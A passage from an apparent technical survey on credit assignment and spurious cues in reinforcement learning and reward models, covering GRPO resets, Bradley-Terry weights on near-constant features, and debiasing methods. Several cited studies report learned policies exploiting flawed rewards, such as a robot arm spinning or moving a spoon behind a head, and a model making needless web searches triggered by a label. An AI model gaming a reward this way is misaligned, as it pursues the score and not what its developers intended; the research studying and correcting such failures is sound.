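In theory, choosing the right place to reset matters a great deal. Samanta and colleagues compare random resets with resets chosen by a perfect guide to the places where the model could do better. If such places make up 10% of those the model visits, their bounds require a hundredth as many samples with the guide and guarantee about five times as much improvement per update. In practice, the model is an imperfect guide. Continuations were almost twice as likely to reach the correct answer when the text before the reset contained no errors.

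Across ten reasoning tests, resetting at the step the model had identified did better than GRPO. On programming problems, it learned two to three times faster than either GRPO or random resets. However, the model must locate the error and write a second group of continuations for each prompt. Extra samples can help by themselves, so such methods need a fair comparison. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* compares its own method, which also restarts answers partway through, with an ordinary GRPO learner that gets additional answers in place of the restarts.

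### When a harmless label triggers the wrong tool

Assigning credit more finely within an answer doesn't correct for misleading cues in the prompt. All the answers in a GRPO group share the same prompt, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without a particular word in the prompt. The model can still learn to act differently when that word is present.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested this with rewards. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running Python code. In each training run they added an irrelevant cue, such as a made-up web-index label, to every factual question. They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue.

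With the web-index label, the model searched the web on 40.1% of simple word problems, compared with 0.9% without it. On harder problems, the figures were 22.6% and 2.7%. Two other cues, a "reference" tag and an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the search rate by 8 to 22 percentage points. In a model trained without cues, the search rates differed by less than two points.

Group comparison did not prevent this, because it correctly rewarded searching on the labelled factual questions. The update made searching more likely on similar prompts, and the label was one of the features that identified them. A needless search often doesn't harm the final answer, so the reward does little to discourage it. Accuracy on the word problems was 83.0% with the web-index label and 84.4% without it.

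Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the formatting instruction went with factual questions:

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Extra searches, harder problems | Extra searches, word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

In the last row, the instruction was equally common with both kinds of question, so it carried no information about which tool to use. This row is the closest to a constant cue, and the instruction had almost no effect. The apparent threshold between 70% and 80% is based on a single training run at each level.

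Placing cues that suggested programming on the mathematics problems produced no comparable increase in Python use on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed at 45 to 50%, so in their account the model had no newly successful habit to connect with the cue. The cue's meaning also mattered, since placing the programming cues on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Competence is a plausible explanation, but with only two kinds of task, its effect is hard to separate from that of other differences between the tasks.

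The false link disappeared when another language model judged each tool call and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. This reduced the extra searches to between 0 and 0.3 points without lowering overall accuracy. The deduction supplies a penalty missing from the original reward, so it depends on the judge correctly identifying unnecessary calls.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. They changed one thing at a time and measured the effect on the model's accuracy. In one test they replaced the model's written reasoning with random reasoning. In another they added a misleading hint to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Ideally, the random reasoning should affect the model's answer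 and the misleading hint should not.

GPT-4 showed this ideal pattern on two of six tasks, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with verifiable rewards, showed it on five. On addition problems, the misleading hint reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 99.8% to 82.6%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 99.6% to 97.8%. Addition was the only task on which the hint significantly affected either model, and the two models differ in many ways besides their training method. Fu and colleagues got better evidence by also following models during training. As training went on, the models relied less on spurious features, and the link between their reasoning and their answers grew stronger. Models trained only to imitate a reasoning model's answers did not show this improvement.

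The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether a shortcut reduces the reward during training. A model that copies a wrong hint answers incorrectly and loses the reward. In the tool experiment, the label always accompanied questions for which searching was useful, so relying on it did not reduce the model's reward.

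## What preference-trained reward models learn about constant features

Developers usually train a reward model for tasks where a program can't check the quality of an answer, such as writing a tactful letter of condolence. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It learns from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use the scores as rewards to train the language model itself, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

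The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of −3 and −4, because both pairs differ by 1.

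Suppose the score is a sum of weights, as it was for the robot, and both answers end with the disclaimer "I am not a lawyer". The disclaimer adds the same amount to both scores, so it cancels. It cancels from the learning rule too. If p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice, each comparison changes the weight of feature i by

Δwᵢ = α(1 − p)(xᵢ in the preferred answer − xᵢ in the rejected answer)

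The factor 1 − p is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the model becomes confident of the right choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining. If a disclaimer appears in both answers, the last bracket is 0, as it was for the hum in pairwise centred TD(0), so its weight does not change, however wrong the prediction was.

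Absolute scores can lead a reward model to penalise the disclaimer. If raters gave −1 to the 20% of answers that are faulty and 0 to the rest, the average score would be −0.2. A model fitted to those scores by squared error, with the disclaimer as its only feature, would give the disclaimer a weight of −0.2, as the robot did with the hum. Comparisons don't have this effect because they contain no average score for the model to assign to the disclaimer.

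But comparisons don't correct the disclaimer's weight either. If it starts at −1, it stays there unless something else moves it, such as a penalty on large weights. Real reward models rarely start from zero, since developers usually build them from a trained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models, differed in how they scored words about agency and words about communion. More preference data reduced the difference, but in one set of reward models it was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons. A constant feature should be even harder to correct than those words, which were not constant, because extra comparisons carry no direct information about it.

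A feature that both answers share cancels out of the comparison exactly only when it adds a fixed amount to the score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make this point about features of the prompt. The best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story, so the type of task affects the comparison even though it is the same for both answers. In a neural network, learning about other features can also shift the effect of a constant one, because the features share parameters.

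### Six informative pairs in a hundred

A feature that is almost always present can be more troublesome than a constant one. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the disclaimer appears as follows:

| Where the disclaimer appears | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers | 94 |
| Preferred answer only | 1 |
| Rejected answer only | 5 |

A reward model with the disclaimer as its only feature predicts a 50% chance in each of the 94 pairs, whatever the weight w. The other six pairs determine w. The answer with the disclaimer won one of them, so the best fit has σ(w) = 1/6, which gives

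w = ln(1/5) ≈ −1.6

Adding another ten thousand pairs with disclaimers on both sides would not change this weight, but changing one of the six choices would change it a lot. With two wins and four losses, the weight would be −0.7. With six losses, it would have no finite best value, because a more negative weight would always fit slightly better.

Six pairs are weak evidence, because a disclaimer that made no difference would still lose at least five of the six about 11% of the time. The standard error of the weight is about 1.1, but the reward model outputs only a score, which doesn't indicate that part of it is based on six comparisons.

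More data in the same proportions would reduce only random error. With 100,000 pairs, 6,000 would be informative and the standard error would be about 0.03. The reward model could still penalise a harmless disclaimer if, for example, a weaker language model wrote most of the answers and always added one, while a stronger model sometimes left it out. The weight would then be a precise estimate of a spurious correlation between disclaimers and weaker answers.

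A reward model penalises the disclaimer less if it can also detect the real cause, as the water sensor helped the robot. Suppose that in 60 of the 94 pairs with two disclaimers, exactly one answer contains a factual error, and that answer loses 50 times. In the five pairs where only the rejected answer has the disclaimer, suppose that answer also contains the only error, and that the sixth pair has no errors. A model with features for both errors and the disclaimer then settles on about −1.7 for an error and −0.3 for the disclaimer.

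### What a policy does with the wrong weight

When every answer contains the disclaimer, the reward model's weight on it has no effect on policy training, because methods such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt. The weight matters once the policy writes some answers without the disclaimer. If the reward model gives a correct answer 1 point more than an incorrect one and subtracts 1.6 points for the disclaimer, an incorrect answer without the disclaimer scores 0.6 points more than a correct answer with it.

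Developers usually restrain the policy by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original language model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities differ from the original model's. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weight of ln(1/5) on the disclaimer therefore divides the odds of writing it by 5^(1/β).

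In the 100 pairs, 97% of the answers had the disclaimer. If the original model writes it that often and nothing else about the answers depends on it, the best policy writes it 87% of the time at β = 1, 56% at β = 0.5 and about three times in a million at β = 0.1. Six comparisons are therefore enough to remove the disclaimer almost completely when the penalty for departing from the original model is weak.

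The policy then produces almost only answers of a kind that made up 3% of the reward model's training data. The reward model's scores for the rest of such an answer may also be unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward inferred from comparisons is underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

### Reward misidentification in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this kind of failure in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts preferences well on new test pairs but produces a policy that performs poorly under the true reward.

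The researchers used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person or scratches an itch. Because they wrote the true reward themselves, they could label as many pairs of runs as they liked and check the outcome. They made runs of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, fitted a reward network to 52,326 pairs, and trained separate policies on the learned reward and the true one.

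| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave the failing policies higher scores than it gave policies trained on the true reward, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than from poor optimisation. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Joint speed had no effect on the true reward, but it correlated slightly with success in the training data. The spinning policy reached speeds far outside that data, so even a small weight on speed produced a large reward. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs.

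The feeding task comes closest to a near-constant feature, because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most training runs. The signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions was therefore nearly as good a guide as the distance. The reward network learned to favour a lower signed difference, and the policy could get more reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head. Unlike a harmless cue, the spoon's position was a real cause, but as in the disclaimer example, the rare cases that could have corrected the error were missing.

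Hiding a causal feature from the reward network did even more damage. In another feeding test, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the network's input left out the food. Its weights on irrelevant joint angles and actions grew, and the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, also without information about the food, so that information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

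Accuracy on held-out pairs did not reliably predict how good the policy would be, and some reward networks with over 99% accuracy still produced bad policies. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, which made performance worse. These results come from synthetic preferences and small networks, with three random starting points for each main result, but the pattern of high test accuracy and poor behaviour is very clear.

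*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), a follow-up, distinguishes this from cases in which the agent receives the true reward and still learns the wrong goal. Its example is the video game CoinRun. The coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so the reward does not distinguish getting the coin from running right, and agents can learn to run right instead.

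### When features rarely come apart

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar problem on text. They used answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that rates truthfulness and instruction following, and defined the true reward as a quarter of the first rating plus three quarters of the second. They then varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training sets. On new pairs with the same correlation, accuracy fell only from 69.3% at a correlation of 0 to 67.6% at 0.9. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The problem is realistic, since the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset. However, both ratings contributed to the true reward, so the experiment shows that a model can give features the wrong relative weights, not that it penalises a harmless one.

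The paper also gives four conditions for comparisons to reveal causes. The recorded choice must reflect the two answers shown. No hidden factor can influence both which answers people see and which they prefer. The features analysed must capture everything in the text that affects the reward. Every combination of those features must have some chance of occurring, a condition called latent positivity.

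A strictly constant disclaimer violates latent positivity, so no amount of data can identify its effect. A disclaimer missing from 3% of answers may satisfy latent positivity, but the estimate of its effect then depends on a few pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this second problem as a statistical difficulty that more data can in principle overcome, rather than a failure of identifiability.

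Hidden factors can also mislead reward models. In another experiment, some simulated users judged helpfulness and mostly wrote requests for help, while others judged harmlessness and mostly wrote provocations. When the type of prompt always matched the user's aim, all three reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried scored just below 55% on cases where the two didn't match. Mixing the prompts between the groups improved all three.

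### Length and formatting

Most work on biased reward models concerns features that vary a lot. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models amplified this mild imbalance. Those shares would give a single feature marking the longer answer a weight of only 0.24 to 0.53. The disclaimer's weight is at least three times as large, because a Bradley-Terry weight depends on how lopsided the choices are in pairs where the feature differs, not on how many such pairs there are.

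RM-Bench, a common test, presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as bold text. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs. A reward model that relies on style therefore does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit a trained reward model. Their method, CIRM, identifies neurons whose activity correlates with length, paragraph breaks, words copied from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the model scores an answer, CIRM holds these neurons, under 2% of the total, at their median values. CIRM is designed to use the Bradley-Terry cancellation, since a neuron held at the same value for both answers adds no direct difference between their scores.

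Patterning, the method of Wang, Donoway and Murfet, changes the training data instead. It estimates how increasing each preference pair's weight would affect the errors on Easy and Hard. It then reweights all the pairs in a way that should raise accuracy on Hard at the expense of Easy, and retrains the reward model.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, unchanged | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, charge for length | 84.0% | 51.3% |
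| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, unchanged | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, estimated effect of length removed | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unchanged | 87.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6% | 56.6% |

CIRM avoids the large losses on Easy, but it changes little on Hard and makes one model slightly worse. It did somewhat better when Shinoda and colleagues used the GRM reward model to label training data for a Llama model, raising that model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 37.5% to 41.9%. A simple length penalty raised the adjusted rate to 44.5%, but lowered the unadjusted rate from 47.5% to 40.2%.

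Patterning raised accuracy by 14 points on Hard and lowered it by 14 on Easy, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. The gain on Hard is weaker evidence than a gain on an independent test would be, because the target came from the same benchmark. On a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

Neither method was tested on a near-constant feature, and both would have trouble with one. CIRM finds its neurons by correlation, which is undefined for a feature that never varies. Patterning can only reweight pairs already in the dataset. In the disclaimer example, counting the one exceptional pair five times would bring the disclaimer's weight to ln(5/5) = 0, but reweighting the other 94 pairs would not affect that weight directly.

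Test sets can also lack the rare cases. Every model and method that Shinoda and colleagues tested scored either 66.67% or 100% on the RewardBench pairs where the preferred answer had less bold text, which suggests there were very few such pairs.

### Separating causes from correlates

Other methods try to make the reward independent of a spurious feature during training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues group answers by the feature, such as by length range, and add a penalty when the distribution of rewards differs between groups. They designed tests for length, flattery, discrimination and "concept bias", in which a topic happens to go with one label. They created the flattery bias by putting "Yes, you are right" at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%.

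Equal distributions are necessary for a reward that ignores the feature, but not sufficient. If longer answers are better on average, forcing equal rewards across lengths also hides part of that real difference in quality. With a strictly constant disclaimer there is only one group, so the penalty for differences between groups is always zero. The 100 pairs would form two groups, one of 194 answers and one of six.

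Developers must also know which feature to suspect. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement. Their model, CausalRM, divides its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training also changes the representation to make that predictor fail. Another term in the training objective requires the two parts together to preserve the original information.

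On mathematics answers from unfamiliar tests, CausalRM picked the better answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. Policies trained on its rewards solved 89.6% of the problems in those tests, compared with 83.1% for policies trained on the standard model's rewards. The standard models also gave markedly lower scores to longer correct answers, penalising length even though it did not make the answers wrong. CausalRM's average score hardly changed with length.

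To test how reward models handle flattery and similar phrasing, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, and to 30% of both in the test. Accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue was 11.4 points lower than with clean training data for the standard model, and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

It isn't obvious why the method should work on this test, because the added phrase does predict preferences in the training data. Under the training objective, it could therefore belong in the part that determines the reward. Yang and colleagues give no theorem that rules this out, so the evidence for CausalRM is experimental. The phrase also varied much more than a near-constant feature would. If the additions were independent, it appeared in only one of the two answers in 68% of pairs, compared with 6% for the disclaimer.

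*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents theorems and a method called CARD. CARD first learns a compressed description of each text, separating the variables that depend on a suspected feature from those that are independent of it. It then trains the reward model only on the independent variables.

They tested flattery and concept bias, varying how far the test data departed from the training correlation. In the concept test, positive shoe reviews in training were about colour and negative ones about size. The table gives each method's accuracy at its worst level of departure:

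| Method | Flattery | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Equal-distribution penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The standard model did much worse than chance on the concept test, so the correlation had biased it towards wrong answers. CARD did best on both, though 0.60 is a modest accuracy. The experiment also used small, older language models.

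CARD's first guarantee doesn't apply to a constant disclaimer, because it assumes that the suspected feature takes at least two values. It also assumes that the text determines the underlying variables, that the learned model matches the true distribution of the data, and that any event involving the spurious variables changes in probability when the feature changes. The guarantee defines a variable as free of bias if it is independent of the suspected feature, so a real cause correlated with the feature would count as spurious.

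A second theorem covers the case where nobody knows which feature might be spurious. It requires several labellers whose rewards are weighted sums of the underlying variables, with enough variety in both the weights and the texts. Every labeller must respond to all the genuine causes, and no spurious variable may influence every labeller. Ng and colleagues did not test this version on text. They note that a spurious factor used by all the labellers would be indistinguishable from a real cause. For example, if all the labellers mark down disclaimers out of habit, adding more labellers with the same habit will not reveal the mistake.

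## How to test whether a cue is harmful and correct its weight

More runs in the humming corridor don't supply the missing comparison, and neither do more labellers who share a habit. The robot's recorded loss rate is 0.2 with the hum, but the rate in silence could be anything from 0 to 1. The hum might therefore raise the loss rate by as much as 0.2 or lower it by as much as 0.8. When data can't identify an effect, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, recommend either calculating bounds like these or looking for further experiments and outside information.

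For the robot, an experiment means varying the hum. Outside information might be a wiring diagram showing that the fan has no connection to the wheels. The diagram could show whether the hum is harmful without any silent runs, but only if it covers everything relevant. It wouldn't show, for example, whether the fan helps to dry the floor.

### Switching the hum off at random

The simplest experiment is to toss a coin before each run and switch the ventilation off if it lands heads. Without this randomisation, a harmless hum could look harmful, as it did when the ventilation mostly stopped at night.

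Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. P(loss | hum) is the loss rate on runs when the hum is on. P(loss | do(hum)) is the loss rate when someone switches the hum on regardless of the time of day or anything else. In the night-time example, these are 0.225 and 0.2. A coin toss makes silent runs as likely by day as by night, so the two loss rates in the experiment estimate the effect of switching the hum on or off.

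How many runs does the test need? Let p₁ be the loss rate with the hum, p₀ the rate without it, and d the difference between them. A standard approximation for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / d²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p₁ = 0.2, the requirements are:

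| Loss rate in silence | Difference | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | about 200 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | about 900 |
| 0.175 | 0.025 | about 3,800 |

Detecting a difference of 0.05 therefore takes about 1,800 runs in total. If silence raised the loss rate to 0.25 instead of lowering it to 0.15, the total would be about 2,200. If the building can do without ventilation on only a tenth of runs, the test needs about 4,600 runs, 460 of them silent.

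Suppose the robot makes 900 runs in each condition and has 180 losses with the hum and 176 without it. The loss rate is 0.004 higher with the hum, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to +0.04. This makes an effect of 0.05 implausible, but not one of 0.02.

The robot also has to behave the same way in both conditions. If it stayed at the dock whenever it heard the hum, those runs would provide no useful data on losses, so the owners should freeze its weights and make it complete every run, as with forced exploration. They should also check what else the switch changes. If silent runs have more losses, the cause could be that the floor dries more slowly without moving air. Playing a recorded hum while the fan is off would separate the effect of the sound from that of the moving air.

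If the floor stays wet for hours after the fan stops, a silent run can also affect the humming runs that follow it. The owners could then randomise whole days instead of single runs, but they would need more runs because those on the same day are not independent.

When nobody can control the switch but the hum sometimes varies, a statistical method called back-door adjustment may replace the coin flip. It takes the separate loss rates for wet and dry floors, as in the earlier check of the night-time record, and averages them using the overall share of wet floors. The adjusted loss rate is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2 with or without the hum. The adjustment is valid if the time of day affects both the fan and the floor. If the fan affects how wet the floor is, adjusting for water hides part of the fan's effect on losses.

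### Removing the cue from the model's input

A cheaper test is to leave the fan running and delete the hum from the robot's input. This shows how much the robot's forecast relies on the hum, but nothing about what the hum does in the corridor. The two tests can give opposite answers:

| Robot | Change in loss rate when the fan stops | Change in forecast when the input is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless hum with a weight of −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
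| Hum causes every loss, but the intercept holds the −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Retraining the robot without the hum input doesn't help either, because in both rows an intercept of −0.2 restores the original forecasts.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues show how strong such reliance can be. They used the PPO algorithm to train agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agents received four useful inputs describing the cart and pole, and eight extra ones that revealed the best action during training. When the researchers replaced the extra inputs with noise in the test, the average return fell from 416 to 15, although the physics of the cart and pole had not changed. The size of such a fall also depends on what replaces the inputs, since noise can push an agent towards wrong actions when a blank input might not.

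### Masking a cue known to be irrelevant

The same researchers trained other agents on the four useful inputs alone. These agents scored 500 in both training and the test. With a pole three times as heavy, they scored about 346 in both, while the agents with all twelve inputs scored 490 in training and 14 in the test. Masking the other eight inputs therefore protected the agents when the shortcut failed, but with the heavy pole it left them with much less reward in training, where the shortcut still worked.

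The method succeeded because the researchers had made the eight extra inputs and knew which ones to remove. Someone who masks the hum is assuming it is harmless, which is what the coin-toss test is meant to determine. Suppose the hum actually causes a loss on 20% of runs in a humming corridor, while a quiet corridor has no losses. A robot that uses both equally often but can't hear the hum learns to forecast −0.1 for each. If nothing else distinguishes the corridors, it can't learn to prefer the quiet one.

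Masking also requires another term in the model to account for the base rate. Without an intercept or a water sensor, the robot that can't hear the hum forecasts 0 on every run, no matter how many losses it has.

### Rebalancing the data

Designers can instead keep the cue and change how often the learner trains on runs with and without it. When the hum was on in 99% of runs, the robot with an intercept but no water sensor needed about 1,400 runs to halve a false hum weight. If the robot relearns from its records and draws half of its updates from silent runs, the weight halves in about 36 updates.

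Rebalancing is fast because it repeats a few runs, but repeating them adds no evidence. A record of 1,000 runs would contain only about ten silent ones. At a loss rate of 0.2, the chance that none of those ten ends in a loss is 11%. If none did, rebalancing would quickly lead the robot to an intercept near 0 and a hum weight near −0.2.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports a successful use of rebalancing on a real robot arm. The arm learned to take a book from a shelf using human demonstrations, not rewards. It had to pull the book out vertically if another book lay on top, and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations showed both movements equally often, but the horizontal one usually appeared with a white background. In tests with a white background, the arm often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The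 arm succeeded in 44% of tests.

Agia corrected this with CUPID, a method introduced in *CUPID* (2025) that estimates how each demonstration affects success. For every action in a set of test runs, CUPID estimates how much slightly increasing a demonstration's training weight would have changed the probability of that action. To score the demonstration, it adds the changes from successful runs and subtracts those from failed runs. The demonstrations that contributed most to failure were horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After Agia used these scores to rebalance the data, the success rate rose to 84%.

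Each rate comes from 25 tests, so successes rose from 11 to 21. A rough 95% interval for the increase is 16 to 64 percentage points, which is wide but well above zero. Other methods of choosing demonstrations did much worse. One trained a classifier to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, but it apparently associated failure with the stacked book, which was present in the failed runs, instead of the misleading background. Two others favoured the horizontal pulls because these varied less, and barely improved the success rate.

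The demonstrations included both background colours, so CUPID had suitable examples to keep. If every background had been white, removing demonstrations could not have added another colour.

Reweighting needs extra care in temporal-difference learning, where each prediction is part of the target for another. Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Selective Credit Assignment* with two states that share a weight w, so that their estimated values are w and 2w. Suppose there are no rewards, so the right weight is 0, and the agent starts with a nonzero weight and learns only from moves out of the first state into the second. The error is γ × 2w − w, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, every update increases the size of w by 9.8%, and after 100 updates it is over 11,000 times its starting size. Updating the second state as well would counteract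 this growth.

Chelu and colleagues prevent such divergence by linking the weight on each step to how fast the eligibility trace fades. They tested this on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, adding noise to about half of the agent's observations. Ordinary learning did far worse with the noise. Giving the noisy steps less weight restored the original performance, but this required knowing which steps were noisy.

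### Editing the scene

When the data lack an informative comparison, a person can sometimes create one. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a problem with a common way of correcting robots, in which a person pushes the arm to show where it should have gone. Pushing an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from a nearby cup, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot can't infer which of these changes the person wanted.

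The FERRET method lets a person edit the robot's surroundings. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves an object until the motion becomes acceptable. A network then learns a cost that falls steadily as the object moves toward its final position. Since the robot's motion hasn't changed, only the moved object can explain the improvement.

In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When Ngui and colleagues corrected the arm's motion, every model they trained learned to avoid the area around both objects. When they moved the laptop instead, the model that received each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned a cost close to the true one. Two others, which had to learn such relations, marked too wide an area as costly, and an older method didn't connect the cost with the laptop at all. Moving the laptop therefore gave better evidence,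 but it helped only the model that could represent these relations well. Ngui and colleagues made all the edits themselves and have not yet tested how other people would use the method.

The same idea could correct the reward model that penalised a disclaimer. The disclaimer's weight of −1.6 came from one win and five losses. A developer could take 20 answers, delete only the disclaimer from each, and ask people to compare the two versions. If they prefer each version ten times, the disclaimer's record becomes 11 wins and 15 losses, and the best weight becomes ln(11/15), or about −0.3.

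Edits of this kind show what people want, which may differ from what causes losses. A person who finds the hum annoying might prefer every run without it, and the robot would then learn to avoid the hum even though it never made the wheels slip.

### Asking whether the outcome would have differed

Other methods change how the agent assigns credit for each outcome, but most evaluate actions rather than cues. Hindsight credit assignment compares the probability that the agent would take an action, before the outcome is known, with the probability that it took that action once the outcome is known. If the two are equal, the action gets no credit or blame.

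Suppose the robot sounds its horn on half of its runs and slips equally often with and without it. Half of the slips then follow a horn, the same as the share of all runs with a horn, so the horn gets no blame. Suppose the robot also drives fast on half of its runs, and slips on 30% of the fast runs and 10% of the slow ones. Three quarters of the slips then follow fast driving, so fast driving gets blamed. If the robot sounded its horn on every run, the probability of a horn would be 1 both before a slip and overall, and the horn would get no blame even if it caused every slip. The same applies to the hum, so this comparison can remove false blame from a constant cue but can't show that the cue is harmless.

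Hindsight credit assignment is harder to use with neural networks. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) compared an improved version of the method with a standard policy-gradient algorithm on 32 Atari games. The improved version did better on 10 games, about as well on 8 and worse on 12. On the other two, it did no better than random play.

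In earlier attempts at this method, before the hindsight model had learned to use later events, a negative return pushed the policy towards whichever action that model assigned the lowest probability. In a small task about crossing a frozen lake, a penalty for falling through the ice led one version of the agent to avoid the holes but never cross. Using advantages instead of raw returns corrected this.

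Even the improved version gave credit for irrelevant details. In a shooting game, it credited the agent for not moving just before a hit, because staying still made the ship's later position more likely. The method could not detect that this position had nothing to do with the points. Schubert addressed this by specifying which parts of each state affect later rewards. This version always did better than ordinary hindsight credit on tasks with added irrelevant details, but, like masking, it requires someone to know in advance what affects the rewards.

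Counterfactual methods estimate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently with everything else the same. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds this into the baseline, which may use later information as long as it doesn't reveal the action. Suppose the robot keeps left on a wet run and slips, for a return of −1. With an ordinary baseline of −0.2, keeping left gets an advantage of −0.8. If the baseline takes the wet floor into account, it is −1, and the advantage is 0. But if keeping left led the robot to the wet patch, an advantage of 0 would be wrong, because the action contributed to the slip.

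Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, illustrate the goal with a task in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the "luck" branch, the reward is equally likely to be 1 or 0 whatever the agent does last, so the last action should get no credit. Their method replaces different combinations of actions in a finished run and averages how much each action changes the return. They prove that actions with no causal effect get zero credit. The method also learned faster than earlier ones, though only in small environments where a table can hold all the values.

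Such methods need a way to work out what would have happened otherwise. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a model that takes a recorded run and predicts how it would have changed under another action if chance events had stayed the same. If the robot compares two separate runs, chance differences in the floor alone give the difference in reward a standard deviation of about 0.57. Using the same floor for both removes this source of noise. Kim and colleagues find that their model is easier to learn than an ordinary predictive model when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the environment.

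Their main way of training the model uses pairs of outcomes produced by the same random events, which a simulator can supply but a real corridor can't. Their alternative adapts an ordinary predictive model. If every training run contained the hum, neither method would reveal its effect, because the model would have to guess what happens in silence. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that observational prediction does not by itself determine what another action would have led to in the same situation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, says that credit from predictive models is only a proxy unless researchers check it by restoring the environment to an earlier state and trying the other action.

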